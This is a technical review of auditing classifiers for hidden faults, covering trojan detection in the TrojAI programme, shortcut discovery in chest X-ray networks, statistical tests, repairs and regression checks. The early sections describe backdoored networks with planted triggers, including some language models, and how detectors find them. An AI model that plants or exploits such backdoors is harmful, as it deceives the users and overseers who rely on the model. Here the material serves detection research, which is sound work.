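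Denain and Steinhardt designed the test to be easy, so the failures are more informative than the successes. Real networks differ in design and training as well as in seed, which would make a subtle fault harder to distinguish from ordinary variation. However, a computer measured the differences between pictures, and a person might notice a small but meaningful detail that barely affects the measure.

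### Detecting trojans in TrojAI

TrojAI, a US intelligence community research programme that began in 2019, tested on a much larger scale whether a program can tell trojaned networks from clean ones. Teams submitted detectors, and testers ran them on hidden collections of networks. In the programme's final report, Reese and colleagues describe two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a network's weights. It is fast and works best on small networks when there are others for comparison, but is much less effective on large ones. Trigger inversion searches for an input change that reliably produces a wrong label. It needs far more computing but was arguably the more successful approach, especially as the networks grew.

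Detectors often overfitted to the networks used to develop them, and methods that worked on images often failed on text. In the two rounds that the testers analysed, combinations of detectors from several teams did better than combinations from one team. This fits the 2023 survey, where people did best with pictures from all nine methods, although that advantage could have been due to chance.

In nine of the first 12 rounds, between 4 and 14 per cent of the clean networks were also wrongly flagged as trojaned by at least half of the teams' best detectors. These networks may have had natural weaknesses that looked like trojans, but the testers did not establish this. In some rounds the networks tended to have received stronger adversarial training, and in others they tended to come from one particular data set, but neither pattern was consistent.

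The testers searched for harmful patches in clean and trojaned networks that classify traffic signs. With small patches on the sign itself, the search sometimes recovered a planted trigger, and the patch it found often looked like that trigger. Apart from those cases, clean and trojaned networks were about equally vulnerable. None of the remaining small patches worked more than 80 per cent of the time, while the planted triggers almost always worked. Natural weaknesses of this kind therefore exist, but they are harder to exploit reliably than the trojans the programme used to test its detectors.

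### From planted faults to natural ones

If natural faults are weaker than trojans, success with trojans may overstate how well a tool would find natural faults. The drop in detection seems to vary. Reese and colleagues reran detectors on language networks whose trojans had fallen short of the programme's usual reliability standard. In a question-answering task, the typical detector's area under the ROC curve fell by less than 0.05. In a later round with large language models, four detectors that had been perfect on strong trojans did worse on weak ones, and the worst did little better than chance. The second test used only 12 networks with weak trojans, and neither test involved images.

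Natural shortcuts are also usually more plausible than planted triggers. A fork has nothing to do with a cicada, so a person who sees forks among the pictures for "cicada" can tell something is wrong. But a picture of a knee with metal screws might look like a reasonable explanation for the label "arthritis", even if the network relied on the screws and ignored the joint.

The benchmark also gave each method the wrong label to investigate and, for trojans that worked on only one class, that class. ImageNet has 1,000 labels, so an auditor without this information would have to look through 10,000 pictures to see ten for each label. For faults that make the network mistake one specific class for another, there are 999,000 possible pairs. SNAFUE's broad search covered only 5,000 of them and concentrated on classes that the network already tended to confuse.

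Multiple choice makes the results harder to interpret. A score of 49 per cent would mean that about 42 per cent of people recognised the trigger if the rest guessed evenly among eight options, but people do not guess evenly. For the trojan triggered by a jellybean texture, FEUD's description of its picture was a dog in a basket with a cake, yet 27 per cent of people chose the right answer, about twice the rate expected from guessing. For the apple, the description included a blue and green object in someone's hands, and nearly everyone chose wrongly. Casper and colleagues suspect that some of TABOR's apparent successes were also accidental, because its pictures were essentially noise that happened to resemble the right option more than the others.

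The baseball, traffic light and cat examples are direct evidence that synthesis can reveal natural faults, and pasting real objects into photographs confirmed those faults. The examples don't show how often synthesis succeeds, and all three come from ImageNet classifiers, for which good image generators and large collections of photographs were available. A generator trained on everyday photographs is unlikely to produce a convincing hospital tag, so the auditor of the arthritis network would need one trained on X-rays. If those X-rays came only from hospitals that don't use tags, that generator probably wouldn't produce a tag either. Optimising the pixels directly would avoid this restriction, but the auditor might not be able to recognise the result.

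## Carrying out an audit and checking what it finds

Any tool gives an auditor only a suspicion, for instance that the arthritis network fails on knees with metal screws. The auditor then has to check whether the network does fail this way, how serious the failure is and whether a repair removes it. Two studies of chest X-rays show most of these steps. *Slicing Through Bias* (Olesen, Weng and colleagues, 2024) examines networks that detect a collapsed lung or atelectasis (a partial collapse). *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) examines a network that detects an enlarged heart.

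### Holding data back

An auditor needs one set of labelled images to find suspicious groups and another to test them, because the group that scores worst out of many does so partly by chance. Bissoto and colleagues divided 223,228 X-rays into 178,684 for training, 22,263 for finding groups and 22,281 for measuring accuracy in those groups.

Olesen and colleagues used 60 per cent of their images for training, 10 per cent for validation and 30 per cent for testing, and repeated the split ten times. They kept one image per patient, so no patient could appear in more than one set within a split. They also set aside several thousand images already labelled by people for whether a chest drain was visible, which let them check whether the classifier used drains as a shortcut, a likely one, without new labels.

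### Finding candidate groups

Olesen and colleagues clustered the network's embeddings separately for patients with and without the disease. They ranked the clusters by the Brier score,

$$\mathrm{BS}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n(h_i-y_i)^2,$$

where $h_i$ is the network's confidence that patient $i$ has the disease and $y_i$ is 1 if the patient has it and 0 if not. A missed case with a confidence of 0.3 adds 0.49 to the sum, and one with a confidence of 0.01 adds 0.98, so confident mistakes count for more. Small clusters have noisy scores. The researchers therefore resampled the images in each cluster and picked as worst the one whose score stayed highest at the favourable end of its range.

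Bissoto and colleagues used Domino but left the correct label out of its mixture model, which lets a hospital assign new patients to groups before anyone knows their diagnosis. Accuracy in the 15 resulting groups ranged from 0.61 to 0.92, compared with 0.80 to 0.95 in groups defined by recorded attributes such as age, sex and the direction of the X-ray beam. The researchers also added two shortcuts to the images, a hospital tag and bright vertical lines. The program separated the images into those with a tag, lines, both or neither. An auditor who knew about only one shortcut would have missed the largest gaps in accuracy.

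*A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* adds radiologists' reports and scanner records to the embeddings. In each test, the researchers planted a fault in 100 small networks, each trained on 1,000 chest X-rays, and audited each network with 300 other X-rays. A fifth of these X-rays belonged to the failing group. The table gives the average precision at 10.

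| What the program grouped | Shortcut (tubes and other devices) | Rare side view | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Images and scanner records | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Scanner records alone | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.36 |
| Images, reports and scanner records | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| No grouping, all mistakes together | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.67 |

Scanner records did best on the rare view because they include the view. With wrong labels, grouping the images was no better than looking through all the mistakes. These scores somewhat overstate what an auditor could achieve, because each run produced up to five slices and the scoring counted only the one that best matched the planted fault. An auditor would have no way to tell which slice that was.

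### Putting a group into words

A developer can't collect more X-rays of "group 10", so someone has to say what its members share. The multimodal framework compares the words in the reports and records of misclassified images with those of correctly classified images of the same class. If $\mu_{\mathrm{err}}(t)$ and $\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}(t)$ are the average weights of word $t$ in the two sets, its score is

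$$\mathrm{DS}(t)=\mu_{\mathrm{err}}(t)-\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}(t).$$

The weights are higher for words that are frequent in one text but rare in most others. The top words included "tube" and "line" for the planted shortcut, and "lateral" for the rare view. For the wrong labels, which affected frontal X-rays, the word was "portable". A person needs to know that portable machines take frontal X-rays in order to understand this clue.

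Bissoto and colleagues compared each group's records with those of all other patients. They kept a property only if the difference was statistically significant and reasonably large, because with 22,000 images even a trivial difference can be significant. One group with an accuracy of 0.76 contained many pacemakers. Another had no strong association with anything in the records, although the collection is unusually well documented. When the researchers replaced CLIP's embeddings with those of a biomedical version, the gaps in accuracy were similar but the descriptions changed, with four of the 15 groups now linked to lung disease, compared with none before. The pacemaker group appeared both times, which makes it more credible.

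Olesen and colleagues had no records that explained their results for atelectasis. After looking at the best and worst slices for patients with and without the condition, they suspected that heart-monitor wires were responsible and labelled 100 images from each of the four slices. Among patients without atelectasis, wires were visible in 95 per cent of the images in the worst slice and 10 per cent in the best. Among patients with atelectasis, the figures were 50 per cent in the worst slice and 99 per cent in the best. One would expect this pattern if the network treats the wires as a sign of disease. The researchers needed only 400 labels to see it because they labelled only the extremes.

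Some groups may have no description that a person could use, such as the X-rays that Halimi and colleagues grouped by their balance of coarse and fine detail. A program can still recognise new members of these groups. Bissoto and colleagues suggest sending patients whose images fall into such a group to a specialist, and keeping the group as a hard test for later versions of the network.

### Why a slice exaggerates a fault

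An algorithm that looks for errors may return only the images in a group that the classifier gets wrong. In the zebra example from Plumb and colleagues, accuracy in the returned slice is then 0 per cent, although the classifier correctly labels 90 per cent of images of zebras with people.

Most slices contain some correct answers too. If the true accuracy is $p$, and the algorithm picks up a share $a$ of the wrong images and a share $b$ of the right ones, the accuracy in the slice is

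$$\frac{bp}{bp+a(1-p)}.$$

For 200 pictures of zebras with people, with $p=0.9$, $a=0.8$ and $b=0.05$, the slice has 16 misclassified images and 9 correctly classified ones, an accuracy of 36 per cent. The description "zebras with people" fits every image in the slice, but it is misleading because the classifier is right on 90 per cent of all 200 pictures.

Measuring accuracy on held-out images does not solve this problem if the program uses the classifier's output to decide which images belong in a group. In Bissoto and colleagues' worst group, the network correctly identified 98 per cent of the enlarged hearts but only 2 per cent of the healthy ones, so it labelled almost every image in the group positive. Its accuracy of 61 per cent is therefore roughly the share of patients in the group who had an enlarged heart.

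The descriptions can mislead too. In a group that Bissoto and colleagues describe as men with a high body mass index, the network caught only 10 per cent of enlarged hearts, and they suggest that doctors review such patients by hand. But by their own figures, it caught 47 per cent among all patients with an index above 40, 48 per cent among all men and 47 per cent among all patients. Unless the combination is far worse than either property alone, most heavy men are at no special risk of being missed, and the low figure comes from how the program chose the group. The network also caught only 17 per cent of cases in a group described as older patients, but 45 per cent among all patients over 60.

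An auditor can avoid this by choosing the description first and then measuring accuracy on every image that fits it, whether or not the classifier labeled it correctly. *LADDER* (Ghosh, Syed and colleagues, 2024) uses this approach. It subtracts the average embedding of a class's misclassified images from that of its correctly classified ones and retrieves the sentences from radiologists' reports that best match the difference. A language model turns these sentences into hypotheses, such as that the classifier relies on chest tubes. LADDER then scores every image in the class for the property and computes the error rate among those that lack it. Because images are selected by the property, the method cannot form a slice just by collecting misclassified images.

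### What people conclude from slices

In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) measured how often people draw correct conclusions from slices. They trained a ResNet-18 to detect objects in COCO photographs and planted no faults. They then ran Domino and PlaneSpot on photographs of aeroplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. For comparison, they also drew groups at random from the network's mistakes. The three methods each produced four groups per object, for a total of 60.

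The 15 participants were computer-science students with some experience of machine learning. Each saw the top 20 images from 12 groups, without knowing which method had produced each group. For each group, they wrote a hypothesis about where the network did badly, marked the images that fitted it and rated how hard it was to write. Three participants saw each group, and they wrote 180 hypotheses in total.

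To test a hypothesis, Johnson and colleagues had CLIP rank the photographs by similarity to the description. They looked through the top 80 and kept up to 40 that matched the description. A hypothesis counted as correct if the network's accuracy on these was at least 20 percentage points below its accuracy on 100 typical photographs of the object. For 44 hypotheses they found fewer than 15 matches, so they could test only 136. The table gives the share that were correct and the results for two other ways of measuring the gap in accuracy.

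| Source of the groups | Correct | Correct, compared with the whole class | Correct, with a narrower search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random mistakes | 35% | 20% | 48% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 41% | 67% |
| Domino | 73% | 53% | 89% |

Only Domino was significantly better than random mistakes in the main test ($p=0.0007$). The difference for PlaneSpot could easily be due to chance ($p=0.38$). These tests treat the hypotheses as independent, although three people described each group, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

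The order of the methods never changed, but the percentages depended heavily on how the researchers measured the gap. When a search engine chooses the test images, the results partly reflect its selection. CLIP tends to pick clear, typical views, and the network detected broccoli in 88 per cent of CLIP's 100 typical photographs but in only 58 per cent of all the photographs with broccoli. The narrower search looks for photographs closer to the description than to the object's name alone. In a trial with five hypotheses, the network was right on 65 per cent of the images from the ordinary search and 35 per cent of those from the narrower one.

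Participants found that about 13 of the 20 images in a Domino or PlaneSpot slice fitted their description, compared with 9 for random mistakes, and they found the slices easier to describe. But how well a description fitted a slice did not predict whether the hypothesis was correct (the correlation was 0.06). When at least 15 images fitted, 60 per cent of the hypotheses were correct, compared with 61 per cent of all hypotheses for the two algorithms. Earlier researchers had often judged a slicing method by whether people could find a common theme in its slices, and this result suggests that this was the wrong measure.

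All three participants gave equivalent descriptions for only 25 per cent of the 40 slices from the two algorithms. For example, they all concluded from one slice that the network failed on broccoli on pizza. For 30 per cent of the slices, all three descriptions were different. The 25 per cent is a lenient count, because two descriptions counted as equivalent if either of two annotators thought so.

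Fifteen students looking at everyday photographs may not represent radiologists looking at X-rays. A radiologist would probably recognise more of what an X-ray shows, but would have the same difficulty judging from a slice how often the network fails on similar patients.

### Testing one hypothesis

Suppose the arthritis network detects 80 per cent of arthritic knees. The auditor suspects that it does worse on knees with metal screws, collects 40 new X-rays of arthritic knees with screws, and finds that the network is right on 22. The measured accuracy is $\hat p=22/40$, or 55 per cent. With $n=40$ and $z=1.96$, the Wilson interval, which Bissoto and colleagues also use, is

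$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}},$$

which gives a 95 per cent range of about 40 to 69 per cent. The class average of 80 per cent lies well outside it. If the true accuracy on these knees were 80 per cent, the chance of 22 or fewer correct answers would be about 0.0003.

The fault is therefore almost certainly real, but the gap could be anywhere from 11 to 40 percentage points. If the hospital had decided that only a gap of at least 20 points justified a repair, 40 X-rays would be too few to show whether one was needed. With 160 X-rays and the same measured accuracy, the range for the true accuracy would narrow to roughly 47 to 63 per cent.

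The calculation assumes that the X-rays were chosen without regard to the network's answers. Johnson and colleagues wrote down what would count as a match for each description and did not look at the network's error rates while choosing images. An auditor should do the same, because it is tempting to decide that a borderline X-ray "doesn't really show screws" after seeing that the network got it right.

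### Testing twenty hypotheses

Slicing programs produce many hypotheses, and some will pass a test by luck. If an auditor tests 20 false hypotheses and each has a 5 per cent chance of passing, one will pass on average. The chance that at least one passes is

$$1-0.95^{20}\approx 0.64 .$$

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5 per cent significance threshold by the number of tests. With 20 tests, each hypothesis must reach $p\le 0.0025$, and the chance of any false alarm is at most 5 per cent. For the 40 X-rays of knees with screws, a single test would accept the hypothesis if the network got 27 or fewer right. The correction lowers that limit to 23. The network got 22 right, so the hypothesis is still accepted.

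A stricter limit misses more real faults. If the network's true accuracy on some group were 60 per cent, it would get 23 or fewer out of 40 X-rays right less than half the time. With 100 X-rays per hypothesis, the corrected test would detect the fault more than nine times in ten. An auditor with a fixed budget may therefore do better to test five hypotheses instead of twenty and use more X-rays for each.

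The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It sorts the $m$ results from the smallest $p$ to the largest, finds the last one for which

$$p_{(i)}\le \frac{i}{m}\times 0.05,$$

and accepts that hypothesis and all those before it. If the smallest four of 20 values are 0.0003, 0.004, 0.006 and 0.03, the limits are 0.0025, 0.005, 0.0075 and 0.01. If the remaining values are all above 0.05, the procedure accepts three hypotheses, whereas Bonferroni accepts one. It aims to keep the expected share of false hypotheses among the accepted ones at 5 per cent or less. That may suit a first screening, when a false alarm costs only a second look. Bissoto and colleagues used Bonferroni to decide which groups had abnormal accuracy and Benjamini–Hochberg to decide which records described them.

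### Finding the cause

A classifier can be less accurate for a group because of something other than the property that defines the group. Earlier studies had found that networks detect collapsed lungs better in one sex than the other, even when the training data contained equal numbers of men and women, but nobody had explained why. Olesen and colleagues found that the networks were more confident of a collapsed lung when a chest drain was visible. In one collection, 49.5 per cent of the men with collapsed lungs had a drain, compared with 42.8 per cent of the women. In the other, the difference was among patients without a collapsed lung, where 23.0 per cent of men and 14.7 per cent of women had a drain.

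They then compared the sexes on test images in which drains were equally common for both. The gap, which had been highly significant ($p<0.001$), was no longer significant ($p>0.1$). Extra training data from the sex with the worse results would therefore not have addressed the likely cause. The evidence is not conclusive, because the ten divisions of the data share patients, which makes small differences look more significant than they are. The two sexes may also have differed in which other diseases they had.

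*Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* (2025) found that a mammogram classifier was more likely to miss an abnormality that involved architectural distortion, where the breast tissue looks pulled out of shape. This held after accounting for breast density, race and age.

### Repair and its side effects

The right repair depends on the cause. Bissoto and colleagues suggest recalibrating the network for a group that shares a medically relevant property, such as age. If the way the X-ray was taken distorts the heart's apparent size, a doctor can order another image. If the network relies on a shortcut, developers can retrain it with the group as a label.

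They tried the last option on the group with many pacemakers, using Group DRO with group membership as the only label. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on patients with and without the disease, rose from 70.0 to 73.2 per cent on images with pacemaker annotations. Only 200 test images had these annotations, so the standard error of each figure is at least about 3 points. The repair may well have helped, but this result is weak evidence that it did.

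Fixing a network's errors on one group of images can make its errors on another group worse. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, explains why with a linear classifier that adds up the evidence for a label. Suppose that in the arthritis network real signs of arthritis count for 2, a hospital tag for 3 and metal screws for 4, and that a missing tag or missing screws count against arthritis by the same amounts. An arthritic knee with a tag but no screws scores $2+3-4=1$, which is positive, so the network gets it right. If developers train the network to ignore the tag, the same knee scores $2-4=-2$ and the network misses it, because the tag no longer offsets the missing screws.

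The score for the worst case, an arthritic knee with neither tag nor screws, still improves, from $2-3-4=-5$ before the repair to $-2$ after it. Alavi proves that in this model, removing more shortcuts never lowers the accuracy of the worst group, though it can lower the accuracy of other groups.

Experiments on real photographs showed the same pattern. Alavi trained networks to tell land birds from water birds, with the background and a watermark as shortcuts. Removing the reliance on the background raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5 to 93.4 per cent. But on images where only the watermark was misleading, accuracy fell from 97.3 to 93.5 per cent. Removing the reliance on the watermark instead lowered accuracy from 91.9 to 86.2 per cent on images where only the background was misleading. When the reliance on both was removed, worst-group accuracy reached 98.2 per cent. Alavi advises developers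 to report the accuracy of every group, since they would have missed both losses by looking only at the worst-group figure.

These repairs worked by editing the training images, for example by swapping the background while keeping the label. Edits that accidentally change the object can greatly reduce accuracy. When 5 per cent of the edited images showed the wrong kind of bird for their label, worst-group accuracy after the background repair fell from 93.4 to 63.4 per cent. A person can catch such errors by checking a sample. In Alavi's test, all 50 sampled images from one faulty type of edit were wrong, so that type was rejected. For a knee X-ray, a person would check that a program meant to erase screws had not also erased a bone spur.

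Ghosh and colleagues try to limit side effects by making a separate repair for each hypothesis. For each one, they build a data set balanced for the suspected property and retrain only the network's last layer on it, which produces one version of the layer per hypothesis. For a new image, the program uses the version whose hypothesis best matches the image. The method depends on choosing the right version, and an image of a knee with both a tag and screws would get only one of the two repairs.

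Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) showed in *Fixes That Fail* that improving one model can make the models that use its output worse, even after developers retrain them. They observed this in a system that detects cars and pedestrians. If a second program uses the arthritis network's confidence to decide which patients to call back, the auditor should retest that program too.

### Retesting after each change

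The confirmed groups from an audit can become a permanent set of tests. These tests are useful because a new version of a system can be more accurate overall and still fail on cases that the old one got right, as Muse and colleagues explain in their work on language-model systems. In the approach they describe, a version fails if its performance on any group drops below a threshold, such as the previous version's score.

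Using the previous score itself as the threshold would be too strict. Even if two versions were equally good, each would score lower than the other on about half of the slices by chance, so with 20 slices almost every new version would fail. The auditor can instead count the images that one version gets right and the other gets wrong. Suppose that in a slice of 200 X-rays, the new version gets 12 wrong that the old one got right, and 4 right that the old one got wrong, so accuracy falls by 4 percentage points. If the 16 changes were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about 8 per cent of the time. This result justifies collecting more X-rays of this kind, but it does not yet prove that the new version is worse on them.

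Retraining a network with only a new random seed changes many of its individual answers. Before blaming a decline on a change in the design or data, the developer should check whether it appears across several training runs of the new version. The auditor also has to replace the test images from time to time, because developers who keep adjusting a network until it passes will eventually fit it to those particular images.

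### Audits of classifiers in use

Bissoto and colleagues wrote in 2026 that nobody had systematically used automatic group discovery to monitor performance. Recent evaluations of breast-screening systems instead compare groups already defined in the records. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (2026) covered 45,602 women and compared screening that used an AI system as second reader to screening by people alone. It found no notable differences across groups defined by X-ray manufacturer, breast density, age, type of screening visit, deprivation and ethnicity.

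That is less reassuring than it sounds, because even a large screening study contains few cancers in each group. With the AI system, sensitivity was 5.7 percentage points lower on one manufacturer's machines, a difference of two cancers out of 35. Among women of unspecified ethnicity it was 6.0 points lower, or five cancers out of 83. Twenty-five of the 29 groups had fewer than 300 cancers. Even with 300 cancers and a sensitivity of 80 per cent, the 95 per cent confidence interval extends about 4.5 points either way.

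*Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results* (2025) makes the same point about trials that follow patients forward in time, and used 306,839 past mammograms to get larger groups. But past images can't show how a system behaves once staff start to use it. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) used both approaches. Its analysis of past images found no systematic pattern of harm to any group, and a trial at 12 screening sites then revealed difficulties in putting the system into practice.

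Bissoto and colleagues cite a review of medical AI devices approved in the United States, in which fewer than 19 per cent of the devices came with results by age group and fewer than 4 per cent with information on race or ethnicity.

*Refined Exclusion in Medical AI* (2026) proposes how a hospital could address this when it buys a chest X-ray classifier. The hospital would test the classifier on its own scanners and patients before using it. If a group had too few cases for a stable estimate, the hospital would record a gap in the evidence instead of assuming that the classifier was safe, and could require a radiologist to check those patients more closely. Staff would link each complaint to the version of the classifier in use at the time, and a single severe error would start a formal review. The proposal does not describe a real hospital, but unlike the research studies, it includes a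 person with the authority to restrict or stop the classifier.

### When an interpretation counts as evaluation

Every test described so far measures what a classifier does. Lee and colleagues argue that an explanation of why it does so could also count as evaluation if it met three standards. The explanation must be falsifiable, so that some test could prove it wrong; reproducible, so that repeated runs and slightly different inputs lead to the same explanation; and predictive, so that it can be used to predict how the classifier will behave on untried inputs.

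A falsifiable explanation lets developers repair a known fault, because they can change the supposed cause and see whether the fault disappears. A reproducible explanation can expose faulty reasoning behind correct answers, and a predictive one can suggest tests for faults nobody has seen yet.

Lee and colleagues illustrate the difficulty using the example of a program that translates English into Spanish and has to choose a gender for "the doctor". Suppose that in its training data all doctors are men and all men are doctors, and that one neuron is active whenever the translation is masculine. The neuron could stand for "doctor", which would mean the program is biased, or for "male", which would not. Both explanations fit the training data and can be reproduced on it. Only a prediction about new sentences, such as a sentence about a man who is not a doctor, can distinguish them.

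They rate four families of methods against the standards:

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention (how strongly a network weights each part of its input) | No | No | No |
| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

These ratings are judgements, and some are debatable. For instance, the "yes" for probes is questionable because a probe can consistently pick out an object's usual surroundings instead of the object, in which case the result is reproducible but its interpretation is wrong.

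The table leaves out slices, but Johnson and colleagues' results allow a rough assessment of them. A description such as "the network fails on broccoli on pizza" is falsifiable, since anyone can collect photographs and count the errors. Reproducibility was poor, as three people agreed on only a quarter of the slices. The descriptions correctly predicted low accuracy on matching photographs between half and three-quarters of the time, depending on the algorithm.

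Knowing why a network fails helps a hospital repair it and predict how it will perform on patients unlike any in the test. Even without an explanation, if the arthritis network gets only 55 per cent of knees with screws right, the hospital can send those patients to a radiologist. If the network associates metal with healthy joints, it should also fail on knees with plates or pins. If the problem is only that the screws hide the joint, it should fail only where they cover it. The hospital could distinguish between these explanations by testing the network on X-rays in which plates leave the joint visible.
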